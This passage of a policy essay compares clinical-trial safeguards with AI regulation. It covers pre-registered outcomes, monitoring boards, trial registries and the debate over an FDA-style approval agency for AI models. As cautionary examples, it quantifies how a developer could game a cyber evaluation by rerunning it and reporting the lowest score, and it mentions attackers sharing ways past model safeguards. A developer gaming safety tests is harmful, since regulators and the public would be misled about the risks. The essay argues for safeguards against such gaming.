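Some harm appears much later. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that had seemed safe in animals at 100 times the human dose. A pilot study gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks, and doctors initially saw no liver damage. In a longer trial, a patient's liver began to fail in the 13th week. The researchers stopped the trial, but five patients died and two others needed liver transplants to survive. A month of limited release could similarly miss misuse by criminals who need three months to learn how to use a model.

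### Fixing the test in advance

A researcher who measures ten outcomes and reports only the best one can make a useless drug look effective. To prevent this, before anyone sees the results, researchers name one or a few primary outcomes in the trial's protocol and describe how they will analyze them.

There is some evidence that fixing outcomes in advance matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their primary outcomes publicly, only two did. Other changes, such as better standard care, may also have made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, but the drop is large enough that fixed outcomes probably explain some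 of it.

AI evaluations have the same problem. The example developer's cyber test has about a 13% chance of passing a model that is exactly at the threshold and should fail. If the company can run the whole test three times and report the lowest score, that chance rises to about 35%, and with five runs it is 51%. The company could prevent this by writing an entry like this before the test:

> The main result is how many of the 20 tasks the model solves, with one attempt at each and a limit of 72 hours. We will repeat an attempt only if the computer crashes, and someone who has not seen the score will decide whether it did. A score of eight or more means the model has reached the threshold. We will report any other analysis as exploratory.

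Anthropic objected that tests specified in advance could miss new risks. The last line of the entry partly addresses this, because the company can still run any other test as long as it says that it chose the test later. Drug rules also allow Phase 1 protocols to be fairly loose except where safety is at stake, while Phase 2 and 3 protocols must be detailed and should include alternatives for foreseeable problems.

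At the end of Phase 2, a drug's sponsor can meet with the FDA, agree on the design of the final trials and record the agreement in minutes. The FDA then presumes that the design is good enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. This gives sponsors a good reason to settle the design early. AI developers would probably also be more willing to commit to a test if a regulator couldn't easily reject it afterwards.

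### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

Many large trials have a data monitoring board, a group of outside experts who see the results while the trial is running. The sponsor and the doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug, so they may not notice that it is causing harm. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harmful, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to find an answer. US rules don't require a board for most trials.

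In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative stopped a trial of hormone treatment in more than 16,000 women about three years early. The breast cancer results had crossed a limit the researchers set in advance, and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

Such limits must be set carefully because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect and a board tests the data five times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Boards therefore often require stronger evidence at early checks, though they may accept more false alarms when looking for harm.

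The example developer could set up a similar board for the months after release. Three outside experts would see its misuse logs every week. The company estimates that its model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year on water companies while its safeguards work, and 2 while attackers share a way past them. If shared methods work for a total of 60 days in a year, the estimate is

0.2 + 1.8 × (60/365) = 0.50,

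which is the company's limit. The board could therefore pause access to the model's hacking tools after 45 days, when the estimate reaches 0.42, to leave some margin. The board would also decide whether a method counts as working, since the company would have a reason to say no.

A board like this would have weaker evidence than its medical equivalent because it would have no comparison group and couldn't see what people did with a stolen or downloaded copy of the model. As in drug trials, where the sponsor usually makes the final decision, the board's advice wouldn't bind the company. If the company had to publish its reasons within a week of rejecting a recommendation to pause, rejecting one would at least be uncomfortable.

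### Registration, and what happens when nobody enforces it

Trial sponsors can also mislead people by publishing only their successes. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the sponsors published all but one of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the results look positive. The researchers could find this out only because the FDA had its own record of the trials.

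A public registry gives everyone such a record. Under a US law passed in 2007, sponsors of most drug trials after Phase 1 must register each trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must generally post the results within a year of finishing.

An AI registry could list each planned test, the model, the main outcome and the date when results are due. The example developer's cyber test of 9 May 2027 would have shown up as overdue the next day. If a test description would help attackers, the company could instead register a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. An auditor who later saw the full text could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the description.

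Registration did not ensure that drug sponsors reported their results. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably subject to the law. Sponsors had reported results within a year for 13% of them, and for 38% by September 2013. Clearer regulations took effect in 2017, and reporting improved. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied 4,209 trials with results due under the new regulations. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%.

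The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, but only after the FDA has sent a formal notice and given the sponsor 30 days to comply. The FDA didn't send its first formal notice until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. It had sent some sponsors preliminary letters, and most of those sponsors then complied. Letters cost very little, so the FDA could have obtained many more trial results years earlier by sending more letters sooner.

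AI developers will probably do better than trial sponsors at publishing on time. There are few of them, and journalists would notice if a famous model had no report. Drug companies also did better than universities in these studies, perhaps because they had staff to handle regulation. The contents of the AI reports are a bigger concern. A drug sponsor must fill in set tables for each registered outcome, so a missing result leaves an obvious gap. California's model reports have no such tables, so even an active Attorney General would have trouble proving that something was missing.

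### The argument over an approval agency

The FDA acquired its powers gradually. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that in 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was toxic. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, Congress extended this to 180 days and required companies to show through trials that their drugs worked.

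Several groups want AI to reach that point without the disasters. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommends an approval gate before a general-purpose model goes on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. *Certified Safe* would also require approval before training. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual approach that would start with notice of large training runs, then add a risk assessment before each run, and perhaps eventually require approval.

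The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) makes the more modest argument that requiring companies to keep records gives officials material they can use in later enforcement. Record-keeping is probably the least controversial part of the FDA model, and S.B. 53 requires only a little of it.

Critics worry most about delay and cost. The paperwork would be cheap for a company that spends $150 million on training, but a ten-month wait would be even harder on AI developers than the six-month wait for an offshore safety case. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that high compliance costs could favor large companies and suggests lighter requirements for small ones. A regulator could shorten the wait by hiring more people. The AI Office is still far smaller than Britain's aviation regulator, which the institute notes has more than 1,000 staff. The institute argues that an EU agency for AI should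 have far more funding than that regulator.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that people who defend computer systems need early access to powerful models, and it favors voluntary testing and a rapid response to specific threats over an approval system. Early access is important, but an approval system can provide it. Drug law lets some seriously ill patients take a drug before the FDA has approved it, and AI law could similarly let vetted security teams use a model before it is approved.

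The same essay raises a more serious objection, which is that it is unclear what "proven safe" would mean for AI. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug for its stated use with patients who didn't, but there is no agreement on which outcomes to measure for a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's outcomes are flexible, so a regulator could choose different ones for different uses. That would help much more with a model for reading X-rays than with one that can do almost anything on a computer.

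The FDA can impose a clinical hold without defining safety, because it can act if the sponsor has left out the information needed to assess the risks. An AI regulator with the same power and a 30-day review period could have asked the example developer in September 2027 for its evidence on shared ways past the safeguards, and held up the release until the developer answered. This would probably be the most useful drug rule for AI today, but the regulator would need expert staff to review applications during the 30 days.

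Models also change after release, while a pill's active ingredient stays the same. Requiring a new approval for every update would be unworkable. A provision Congress added to American medical-device law in 2022 offers a possible solution. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device, including one that uses AI. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under a similar rule, the example developer could get advance approval for routine fine-tuning that passes a fixed set of tests, but would have to apply again before giving the model new hacking tools.

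*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by regulating the company instead of the model, because frontier AI changes too fast for model-based rules. S.B. 53 already partly does this, since a safety plan covers the whole company. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, so a regulator would also need some power over individual releases.

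The strongest reason for requiring approval is that some releases can't be recalled. In 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. Inspectors couldn't do the same for a model's weights once a company had published them. A developer that sells access through its own service can withdraw the model within minutes, though it can't undo harm that has already happened. It would make sense to require approval before a company publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and only a short wait before it sells access.

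American courts might not allow the government to require approval for AI models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approving tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint, meaning government censorship before publication, which the First Amendment usually forbids. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval process would give developers enough legal safeguards even if the First Amendment protects language models. Approval would probably be easier to defend if it depended on what a model can do, such as break into computers, rather than on the opinions it expresses.

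An American FDA for AI looks politically unlikely soon. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, who was leaving the White House, had ruled out formal licensing. Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. It would be modeled on FINRA, a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body. No such body seems to exist as of early December.

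An approval agency still has prominent supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October (Shibu 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits instead, because the White House could control an agency. An independent body would be better protected from politicians, but it would also need protection from AI companies if they paid for it and helped run it.

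Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new rules but finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to build the next ones. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. In a drug trial, the sponsor proposes the criteria in its protocol, and the ethics board and the FDA can each stop the study. AI developers could also propose the criteria, as long as someone outside the company could block a model before the company used it.
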